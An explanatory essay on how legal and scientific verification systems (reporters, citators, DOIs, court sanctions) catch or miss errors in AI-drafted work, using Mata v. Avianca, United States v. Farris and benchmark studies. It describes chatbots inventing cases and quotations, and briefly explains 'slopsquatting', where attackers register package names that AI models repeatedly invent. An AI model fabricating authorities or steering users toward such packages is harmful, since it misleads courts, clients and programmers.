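# How existing professional checks catch, or miss, errors in AI-generated work

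## What a verification institution is, and how AI errors meet one

A verification institution is the standing set of records, roles, rules and penalties that a field uses to check work, set up before AI produced much of that work. Fields need these checks because most people who use the work cannot redo it. A judge does not repeat a lawyer's research, and a doctor does not rerun the trial behind a drug. Courts publish their decisions in numbered volumes, let two sides attack each other's arguments, and punish lawyers who mislead them. Scientific journals send manuscripts to referees, hospitals log harm to patients, and programmers run tests before they release code.

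Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft a good deal of that work, and they can write false statements as fluently as true ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 court cases the models cited. About a quarter of the citations from early models pointed to no real case or to the wrong one. The rate fell to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Invented cases rarely reached courts before language models, though the paper cites an example from 2009. Older errors were usually of a different kind. In 1993, for example, a lawyer rested an argument on a single decision and did not mention that a higher court had vacated it. It is an open question how well checks developed for the old mix of errors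 catch the new one, and the answer differs a lot between fields.

### Review rules and AI-text detectors

A rule that "a human must review" AI output falls far short of a verification institution. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that error detection by an overseer depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Naming a reviewer does not ensure any of these conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which a person is in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change anything.

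*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and calls the whole idea incoherent for general-purpose AI, because serious review uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save. That seems too strong as a general claim, since looking up a court decision usually takes far less time than writing the argument that rests on it. The objection does apply where a reviewer has to redo the reasoning to judge it. Verification institutions therefore help in large part by making checking quick and giving somebody a motive to do it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on the auditing literature to warn that verification can also turn into ritual, as when a checklist asks for a paragraph of justification and authors learn to write the paragraph.

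AI-text detection can also be confused with verification. Detectors have become very good at telling whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a large set of test documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. But knowing who wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is right. *CrisisFake* (2026) points out that, during disasters, a person can post a false rumour and an AI system can restate an official warning accurately. A detector might help a busy checker decide where to start, but it cannot check whether the text is right.

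### Kinds of error

The simplest error is a fabricated citation, which refers to a source that does not exist. For example, a self-represented litigant (someone conducting a case without a lawyer) cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" in a Nevada court, but there is no such case. An existence check exposes this error. The checker looks up the source and checks that its name and number match, because some fabrications attach an invented or borrowed name to the number of a different, real decision.

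A false quotation is harder to spot. In a Colorado case that Liu and colleagues describe, the plaintiff attributed a sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. A real source that does not support the claim is even harder to spot. A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a real defamation decision for a rule on a point that the decision never discusses. Such a citation passes an existence check, and the error can be found only by a support check, which means reading the source to see whether it supports the claim.

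Sources also go out of date. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, records four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and reliance on repealed law in one Colorado case from November 2025. The repealed law was once valid, so a checker who finds and reads it may still believe it applies.

An omission leaves nothing on the page to look up. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted in research papers, and every AI reviewing system struggled when the error was something missing. Sometimes the judgement is wrong even though every source checks out. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that scans head images for bleeding. If it misses a bleed, the right answer can't be looked up, so a competent second reader has to look at the same image, or the patient's later course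 reveals the mistake.

### The four steps of a check

Whatever the error, a check has to complete four steps. Someone looks at the work, that person recognises the error, someone can stop the work or force a change, and the correction reaches the people who relied on the work. The middle two steps correspond roughly to the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set out. The last step is easy to forget because checkers tend to feel finished once they have found and fixed a mistake.

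Checkers often examine only part of a document, and a fixed number of checks is less likely to catch a given error as the document grows. If a brief has one bad citation and a clerk checks ten at random, the clerk has an even chance of finding it among 20 citations but only a one in ten chance among 100. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulated audits, where a fixed amount of checking is least informative when a document is mostly correct with a few hidden errors. This matters for AI drafts because the newer models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues put more citations into each document than the older ones did.

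### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Judge P. Kevin Castel described the next five months almost day by day in his 34-page opinion, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

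Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at a small New York firm, wrote Mata's response, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. The firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit for suing, then asked for cases supporting that argument, and then for more cases. ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that no court had issued.

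LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the filing of 1 March was true. Although he was formally its reviewer, he had read it only for flow and grammar and had not opened any of the cases it cited. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Schwartz did search for a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it. (His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before a later one in April.) He thought the case might be unpublished or might have been appealed. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel found that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming what he had reason to suspect. Schwartz had also confirmed that two of the cases from ChatGPT were real, so knowing that a machine had produced the list would not have been enough to tell the real citations from the fake ones.

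Avianca's lawyers were the first to report the problem. Theirs was an adversarial check, meaning one done by someone who gains if the work is wrong. In a five-page reply on 15 March, two weeks after the filing, they told the court that they could not find most of the cases, listed seven of them, and said that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The reply combined an existence check with a support check. But an opponent cannot order a correction. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew anything.

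The court, which had the power to act, ran its own search and also failed to find several of the cases. On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions and warned that the court would dismiss the suit if he did not comply. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. He then filed the text of eight decisions, mostly in excerpts, six of which ChatGPT had generated. The *Varghese* text begins with a claim over one man's death and drifts into the complaint of another man, whom the airline had bumped from an overbooked flight. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that it was not genuine. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions (penalties from a court or professional body). Avianca's lawyers had taken 14 days to raise the alarm, and the admission came 71 days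 after that.

In June Castel dismissed Mata's suit as too late and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, so it bore the cost of exposing the fake cases itself. Castel said the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up after Avianca's reply or his April orders. He ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. The fake *Varghese* text still circulated for a few days. Castel had attached it to his own opinion as a warning, and according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both major legal databases at first loaded it, complete with links.

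### The catch rate

*Mata* is one case in which a check worked, though slowly. The catch rate measures how often such checks work. It is the number of errors a check detects divided by the number of errors present, which is hard to know. For example, two imaginary fields that each record 100 errors in a year could have different catch rates, because one may contain more undetected errors than the other.

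| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present in the year's work | 125 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught and recorded | 100 | 100 |
| Errors nobody caught | 25 | 1,900 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |

The two fields look the same from their records alone. The trend doesn't help much either. If Field B records 200 errors the next year, its members may have made twice as many mistakes, or they may have made the same number and caught twice as many by checking harder.

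Law's best-known list, Charlotin's database, leaves out errors that nobody caught. Charlotin acknowledges that it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, not all fake citations. It held 2,184 cases in October 2026, by the vendor Vaquill's count. A case appears only if somebody noticed the error, a judge wrote about it, and Charlotin learned of the decision. As UNC Law Library's account puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Law may even look worse than other fields because more of its errors are caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* notes that court proceedings are public and that lawyers face sanctions, which makes their errors easier to track. Charlotin told the magazine in 2026 that new decisions had levelled off at roughly 350 to 400 a quarter. That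 could mean that fake citations had stopped spreading, or that judges had tired of writing about them.

To get the missing number, someone has to count errors independently of the check. A rare example, unrelated to AI, comes from American hospitals. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) had already identified harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, it then checked what the hospitals had recorded. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals' systems captured 94 of 266 harm events, or 35%, and missed 49%. The investigators could not tell for the remaining 16%, so the true catch rate is between 35% and 51%.

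Staff most often missed events because they did not consider them harm, so they failed to recognise errors they could see. Of the 48 captured events on which investigators had enough information, hospitals had looked into the causes of only 17 and changed something after only 11. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, had put the catch rate at 14%. Some of the apparent improvement may be because the later study also counted events that other surveillance systems picked up.

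Planting errors is another way to know how many there are to find. Liu and colleagues assembled 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty, mostly by altering genuine court briefs from before 2022. An AI system built on GPT-5 with access to search tools caught 84.4% of the faults. It scored only 55.0% on a measure that also counts false alarms, so a system with a high catch rate can still wrongly flag many correct citations. Planted errors also may not resemble natural ones, a limit that *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges for the 100 it planted.

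*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates how many references across a whole literature are fake. It treats the share of references that matched no known source before language models arrived as the normal rate of clerical error, and any later excess as invented references. The estimate doesn't show which references are fake, but a journal that counted the fake references it caught could compare its count with the estimate.

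## Public records to check against: citators, reporters and DOIs

Checking that a cited source exists requires a record that the person who wrote the citation does not control. For American court decisions, that record is the reporter, a numbered series of volumes in which a publisher prints opinions. A citation gives the case's location in the series. For example, CSU Stanislaus breaks 163 U.S. 537 down into volume 163 of *United States Reports*, starting at page 537. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 Supreme Court decision that allowed racial segregation, begins on that page. A full citation also gives the case's name and date, as Boston College Law Library explains, so a checker can compare the name with the case printed at that location. If a chatbot has invented the case, the location either doesn't exist or contains a different case.

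Many court decisions have several citations because more than one publisher prints them. Others appear only in a commercial database, under a number its owner assigned. Wiki Law School's *Manual of Legal Citation/Cases* notes that many states have adopted public-domain citations, which don't depend on any private publisher.

### How a citator works

A real decision can be useless to a lawyer because a higher court has reversed it or later courts have rejected its reasoning. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and describes how they treated it. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, traces the idea to the early nineteenth century, when the jurist Joseph Story suggested marking a printed table of cases with letters such as D for doubted and O for overruled. In 1873 Frank Shepard began selling lists of later citations to Illinois decisions. According to Access to Law's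 *The Complex Relationship between Citations and Citators* (2015), he printed them on gummed paper, and lawyers pasted them into the margins of their reporters. Shepard's now belongs to LexisNexis. Its main rival, KeyCite, dates from the 1990s and belongs to Thomson Reuters, which runs the Westlaw database.

To build a citator, the publisher identifies the earlier cases cited in each new decision and adds the decision to each case's entry. Part of the entry is direct history, meaning later stages of the same lawsuit, such as an appeal. The rest comes from other lawsuits, and someone has to judge how each later court treated the earlier case. Shepard's describes this treatment with a fixed list of phrases that have written definitions. "Criticized by", for instance, means the later court disagreed with the reasoning or result, even if it had no power to overrule the case. KeyCite draws its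 phrases from the wording of the later opinions, and Kirschenfeld found no published definitions for them.

A citator puts a coloured signal beside a case to summarise how later decisions have treated it. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compared the two services' signals on 1,000 decisions that both databases returned for the search "admissibility of evidence".

| Signal | Meaning | Share of the 1,000 cases |
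|---|---|---|
| KeyCite red flag | No longer good law | 2.4% |
| KeyCite yellow flag | Some negative treatment | 20.3% |
| No KeyCite flag | Neither of these applies | 77.3% |
| Shepard's red | No longer good law | 2.6% |
| Shepard's orange | Validity questioned | 0.8% |
| Shepard's yellow | Possible negative treatment | 23.2% |
| Shepard's green | Positive treatment | 24.5% |
| Shepard's blue | Significant analysis available | 47.6% |
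| No Shepard's signal | No indicator assigned | 1.3% |

A red flag in Westlaw's citator means that at least one point in the decision is no longer good law, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Tip of the Week*, but that point may be unrelated to the one a lawyer wants to use. Vanderbilt University Library says the only way to find out is to read the later cases carefully.

KeyCite and Shepard's both gave a yellow signal to *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 federal decision in Kirschenfeld's sample. They also identified the same later case as the most negative, with KeyCite labeling it "declined to follow" and Shepard's labeling it "criticized". A much simpler program that searched opinions for stock phrases found another decision, which noted that a federal appeals court had overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds" in 2003.

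No traditional citator signal means "this case does not exist". Lawyers who pasted Shepard's gummed lists beside printed opinions already knew that the opinions were real. A citator therefore exposes an invented case only incidentally, when a search for it returns nothing. A lawyer can easily explain away an empty result, as Schwartz did in *Mata* when he supposed that *Varghese* might be unpublished.

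If a chatbot attaches an invented name to a real citation number, the citator returns the entry for a different case. That entry often has no warning, since more than three-quarters of the cases in the LexisNexis comparison had no KeyCite flag. A lawyer who only looks for red flags would see nothing wrong. Duke's law librarians warned in *Good Law Bad Bot* (2013) that the absence of a flag doesn't mean "all clear". In one sanctions case, lawyers ran their brief through a Westlaw tool before filing it and reported that the tool "didn't flag us for any obviously bad case law", according to correspondence quoted by Clearbrief, which sells software for checking briefs.

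### How often citators are wrong

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the best-known test of citators in 2018. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, he started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published in January 1984. He then collected 357 later citations to those decisions that at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite) had labelled negative, and read the opinions himself.

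Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that a researcher found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A citator failed if it omitted a negative citation, labelled it positive or neutral, or called it negative but described it wrongly. All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 instances he examined.

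Some of the disagreement came from false warnings, which waste a lawyer's time but do less harm than missed ones. The omissions involved unpublished decisions, which may matter less to lawyers, according to a review of the study on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. The labelling errors were more worrying. Of the four cases in the sample that the Supreme Court later overruled, each citator mislabelled at least one, and one citator described three as something other than overruled.

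These rates could understate or overstate what lawyers miss. Hellyer's sample left out any negative citation that all three citators overlooked, so the real failure rates may be higher. But when a citator gives an overruling a mild label such as "distinguished by", a lawyer who opens the later case can still discover the overruling. The citators may also have improved since 2018.

In an earlier, smaller test, Kirschenfeld found 17 instances in which the two main citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, pointed to the same later case but described it differently. Kirschenfeld judged Shepard's right in 11 and KeyCite right in nine, with both wrong in two. One court, for example, had listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* among the decisions that a Supreme Court ruling had undercut. KeyCite labelled this "disagreed with", although the court was reporting what the Supreme Court had done. Seventeen instances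 are too few to rank the products, but they show how much the labels depend on interpretation.

Newer comparisons come mostly from companies that have a product to sell. In LexisNexis's own study, Shepard's and KeyCite marked nearly the same share of cases as bad law, about 25 cases each, but these may not have been the same cases. John Rizner, who led the development of a rival citator at the legal software company Filevine, looked up *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* in both databases. According to Legal Tech Monitor, he found 28 negative treatments in reported opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. Those figures are consistent with 12 shared decisions out of 29. If that is right, a lawyer using only Lexis would have missed 16 decisions, and a lawyer using only Westlaw would have missed one. However, this comparison covers only one case, which a competitor chose.

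Language models might take over some of the labelling. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, reused Hellyer's annotations to test four models on 239 later decisions. They gave each model the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case and asked what the later court had done to it. The best score was 79.1% with five broad categories and 67.7% with the finer labels that citators use. The top model on the broad categories, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 70% of the 30 instances in which the earlier case had lost its force. Much stronger models now exist, but the test gave the models the right paragraphs, which a working citator would have to find first.

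Some companies have built citators without human editors. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reports that Paxton claimed 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples, which tested only whether its citator could tell if a case had been overturned or upheld. Filevine's product also searches for similar reasoning, so it can in principle find contradictory decisions that don't cite each other, which a citator that only follows citations can't do.

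### *Varghese* in the databases

Only a court can add a decision to the law reports, which keeps most invented cases out, but a court can let a fake in by quoting it. That is how *Varghese* got into Westlaw and Lexis, despite a watermark on Judge Castel's copy warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library recounts that the links the databases added to the text led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with a picture of the fake opinion, so readers could still see it but the databases no longer treated its words as case law.

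By 2026 both companies routinely added notices to such decisions. Westlaw usually adds a note within a day or two that the document discusses "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and that links to them are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was replacing its older disclaimer with a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked by a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. Lexis also planned to let users jump to the first suspected fake and see the type of error, such as an invented case or a false quotation from a real one. The triangle marks the decision that discusses the fake, so someone who searches for the fake by name still has to find that decision to learn that it is fake.

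Lexis and Westlaw had occasionally linked a fake citation to the real case with the same number, which made the fake look genuine. The new Lexis system does not link suspected fakes to anything, and UNC Law Library expected Westlaw to do something similar soon.

On 5 June 2026, Lexis had its older disclaimer on 889 decisions and Westlaw had its own on 797. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at about the same time.

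| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are fairly close, but Charlotin lists more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. One likely reason is that many state trial-court rulings never reach the commercial databases. Charlotin and the companies may also use different criteria for which cases to count.

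The treatment of *Varghese* seems to have worked. By June 2026 only one other court had cited it, as a warning in a 2026 disciplinary case, and neither database linked to it. *Mata* had 289 later citations in Shepard's and 265 in KeyCite. But *Varghese* is an easy test, because it is probably the most famous fake case in American law and Castel had labelled it clearly.

Fakes that a judge mistakes for real cases are more dangerous, since nobody knows to add a notice or block a link. D'Avola, in *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*, describes how this could happen in England. At ICLR, D'Avola's employer, a legally qualified law reporter and a team of desk editors check every citation before a decision appears in its law reports. But the National Archives puts thousands of other judgments online each year, and lawyers could later cite a fake in one of those as authority. Search tools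 may index even a fake that the judge has exposed, because it still looks like a citation. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, warns that fakes could also spread through brief banks, the collections of old filings that lawyers reuse, and look more legitimate with each copy. That is plausible, but *Varghese*, the only fake whose later citations UNC Law Library traced, has hardly spread.

### DOIs, PubMed and Google Scholar

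Most recent scientific papers have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that the publisher registers along with the title, authors and journal. Crossref is the main DOI registry. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, gives each paper its own number. A checker looks up the code and compares the record with the reference. As with court citations, an invented reference may have a code that matches no record or belongs to another paper.

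Many references have no code to look up. In a 2026 audit for *The Lancet* of 125.6 million references in biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues could check about 97.1 million (77%) by DOI or PubMed number, according to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). A checker has to search for other references by title, and a failed search is weak evidence of fabrication. The source may be a real book or report that the index doesn't cover, or the author may have mistyped the title. A failed search in a law reporter is stronger evidence, because the pages in a volume run in sequence and anyone who opens it can see whether the cited case is there.

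Badalova and Mayr tested five lookup programs on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute such errors to incomplete records, limited database coverage, and programs that misread reference lists in PDF files. They recommend that a person check anything a program flags.

Science also has little that resembles a citator. Kirschenfeld observed in 2016 that medical indexes did not label papers by how later papers had treated them. Journals issue retraction notices for papers they withdraw, but most findings that later research overturns never get one. A reference can therefore pass a DOI lookup even though specialists stopped believing the paper years ago.

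Google Scholar is easier to contaminate than Crossref, because nobody has to register a paper for it to appear there. Google's software collects papers from the web and also creates entries, marked "[CITATION]", for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. If several authors copy the same invented reference, it can get an entry, and some non-existent papers already have one. A checker who finds the title there may take the entry as proof that the paper exists. The *Lancet* audit and the other large audit that Badalova and Mayr describe both used Google Scholar as one of their sources, so they may also have counted some fakes as real.

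### Software packages

Software has the least dependable public record for checking whether something exists. Programmers build on packages of reusable code, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register a package name that nobody else has taken.

When an AI assistant tells a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer discovers the mistake. But AI models sometimes invent the same name repeatedly, so an attacker can register it and upload harmful code. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". The next programmer who gets the same advice will find that the package exists and installs normally, so the existence check no longer catches the AI's error.

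A programmer therefore has to check who published the package, how long it has been available and whether established projects use it. Lawyers don't face quite the same problem, since no one can add a new opinion at page 537 of an old volume.

### Who can use the records

The main citators are commercial products, and even lawyers have uneven access to them. Schwartz's firm, for example, had limited access. Bar associations provide some of the missing access. In 2013 Fastcase, which made the phrase-searching program in Kirschenfeld's study, was free to members of the North Carolina bar and about 25 other bar associations, according to Duke Law. By 2024 the merged company, vLex Fastcase, was also introducing a new citator to bar associations, starting with Florida and Louisiana.

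People without a lawyer, who account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, can't use these memberships. Some law libraries help. Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification*, for instance, lists KeyCite, Shepard's and BCite, and people who can visit during opening hours can use the first two on the library's Westlaw and Lexis computers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) mentions a self-represented litigant in New York who told the court he lacked access to specialised legal tools.

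The nonprofit Free Law Project offers CourtListener, a large free collection of court decisions. Demir and Canbaz needed the later decisions in 329 of Hellyer's citing relationships, and in August 2025 they could retrieve the text for only 239, or 73%. CourtListener didn't have some of the decisions, and others had only a LexisNexis citation that was hard to match. Someone who finds a case there can be confident that it exists, but if the case is missing, they can't easily tell whether it is fake or just not in the collection, and would often need a paid database to find out.

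### Requiring links or copies

National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that courts require a working link for every decision, statute or other authority in an electronic filing, leading to an official source or to a reputable database that the court can reasonably access. About 300 judges had already issued orders on AI use, many of which require lawyers to disclose it or to certify that they have checked the output. The article regards these orders as redundant, because lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them. Adding links would force lawyers to look up each authority before the court receives the filing. Judges in New York's Commercial Division have been able to require links to legal authorities since 2020.

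Westlaw and Lexis have both accidentally linked fake citations to real cases, so the proposal is too optimistic in relying on the claim that nobody can link to a case that doesn't exist. A lawyer or an AI drafting tool could make the same mistake. Somebody still has to compare the name in the brief with the name of the linked case. The model rule also exempts self-represented litigants unless a court orders otherwise. That spares people who may have no database to link to, but it leaves out the group behind most of the known American cases.

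Ryan Walter's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) proposes that lawyers submit an "authentication folder" containing a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the citations with the folder and reject any document that cites a case missing from it. Walter argues that lawyers wouldn't need advanced research tools to comply, because they could save each case as they read it. He also argues that an invented case would always fail this check because it has no text.

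*Mata* is a counterexample, because LoDuca filed copies of fake cases when Castel demanded the opinions. Software that only checked whether each citation had a matching file could have accepted the fakes.

A filing system could avoid this by fetching each decision itself from a record that the parties can't alter, then comparing the name, number and date. It would need a more complete public collection than CourtListener was in 2025, or an agreement with the commercial databases. It could also attach the decisions it found, so an opponent without a subscription could read them. A lawyer could still misdescribe a real case, but links or copies would help anyone willing to read the case find the misdescription faster.

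## Checking that a source exists versus checking that it supports the claim

Anyone who can search the right database should get the same answer in a minute or two about whether a source exists. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to find the relevant passage and judge whether it backs up the sentence that cites it.

Part of a support check is mechanical, such as searching a decision for the words a brief quotes from it. The rest takes legal judgement, partly because courts describe many arguments and events without endorsing them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe an AI research tool that reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game. A decision can also be summarised accurately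 and still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the lawsuit.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The true share may be higher, because a judge has to read the source to discover this kind of error.

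### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris appealed a federal sentence that a judge had increased because of his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), published on 3 April, deals only with those briefs and does not decide the appeal.

The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources Howe cited. He had attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. All three sources are real. The judges looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none, so Howe had probably not mixed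 up his sources.

The briefs also misstated both decisions. Howe wrote that the court had reversed the sentence increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did overturn an increase, though on a narrow point about counting that had nothing to do with Farris. In the invented quotation, the court found no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed anyone, although he had conceded that he did.

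Howe said that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He admitted that he had not properly verified it. He had never been disciplined in a 40-year career. The judges said that citing real authorities did not excuse him. They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also ordered new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal.

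All three sources would have passed an existence check. Searching them for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations, but Howe would have had to read *Washington* and *Anthony* to discover that he had their outcomes or reasoning wrong.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases have promoted their own AI tools as a solution to invented cases. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The resulting citations usually lead to real documents, but the search may return the wrong document or the model may misread the right one.

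In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three such tools 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so they could not select ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. The Westlaw tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held.

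LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider citations to real documents that don't support the claim potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) encountered this problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might give a plausible answer but cite a case that says something else.

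The products have changed since 2024, and Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested two newer ones in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw's tool 58%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the background from each question. The two studies used different tools and questions, so they do not show whether the products improved.

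The researchers' own system scored 83%, but some of its apparent errors came from gaps in the answer key, which government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling. The lawyers had missed five states, for example, on programmes that help unemployed people start businesses. After corrections, the system scored 92%. Afane and colleagues made these corrections mainly to their own system's results, so its lead over the commercial tools is probably smaller than the difference between 92% and 64%.

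### How often chatbots invent cases

General-purpose chatbots can draft legal documents without searching a legal database. Liu and colleagues measured how often eight ChatGPT models invent cases. Each model had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point, so these are the models that people without a lawyer would probably have used. The researchers reconstructed their 92 prompts from filings that already contained AI-invented material, so ordinary legal requests might produce fewer invented cases.

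The rates count only fake cases, all of which an existence check would catch, and leave out real cases that a model misdescribed. The rise from 1.23% for an early GPT-4o model to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the experiment does not explain it.

GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations each. The median for one GPT-4o model was 105. A judge is less likely to know less-cited cases from memory, so a model that invents fewer cases can still leave more citations to look up.

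The experiment ends with GPT-5.1, so it gives no fabrication rate for models released in 2026. Demir tested several small, cheap models from 2026 on a related problem, whether they admit that none of the available authorities fits. Each question contained a passage from a court opinion, without its description of what a cited case had decided (the holding). The model had to pick the missing holding from five options or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was right.

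The six models that generate text chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. The most cautious model, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, and it chose a wrong holding in 30%. But Jev also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with under 8% for each text-generating model. Accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a probability model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more questions to a person. Larger models, or the same models with more time to reason, might do better.

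### An AI citation checker

To test AI citation checking, Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs. They added 300 case summaries that language models had written for an earlier study. They checked these summaries against Westlaw and found that only 42 were accurate. They held back 390 of the 1,300 excerpts and summaries for the test.

The checker was an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step. It listed every citation, quotation and stated legal rule in an excerpt and marked each one as correct, false or pending. It could then search the web, look up a citation in CourtListener (a free case database), and open an opinion or search inside it. It updated the list after each step, up to a limit of 30. GPT-5 used 15.3 steps on average, and its catch rate was 84.4% with the tools and 58.2% without them.

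The table gives the number of planted or confirmed errors in the whole dataset and the share that two systems caught in the test. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with similar tools.

| Error | How it was made | Number | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Invented volume, series and page | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Name or number swapped for another real case's | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
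| Wrong page | Different page of the same decision | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
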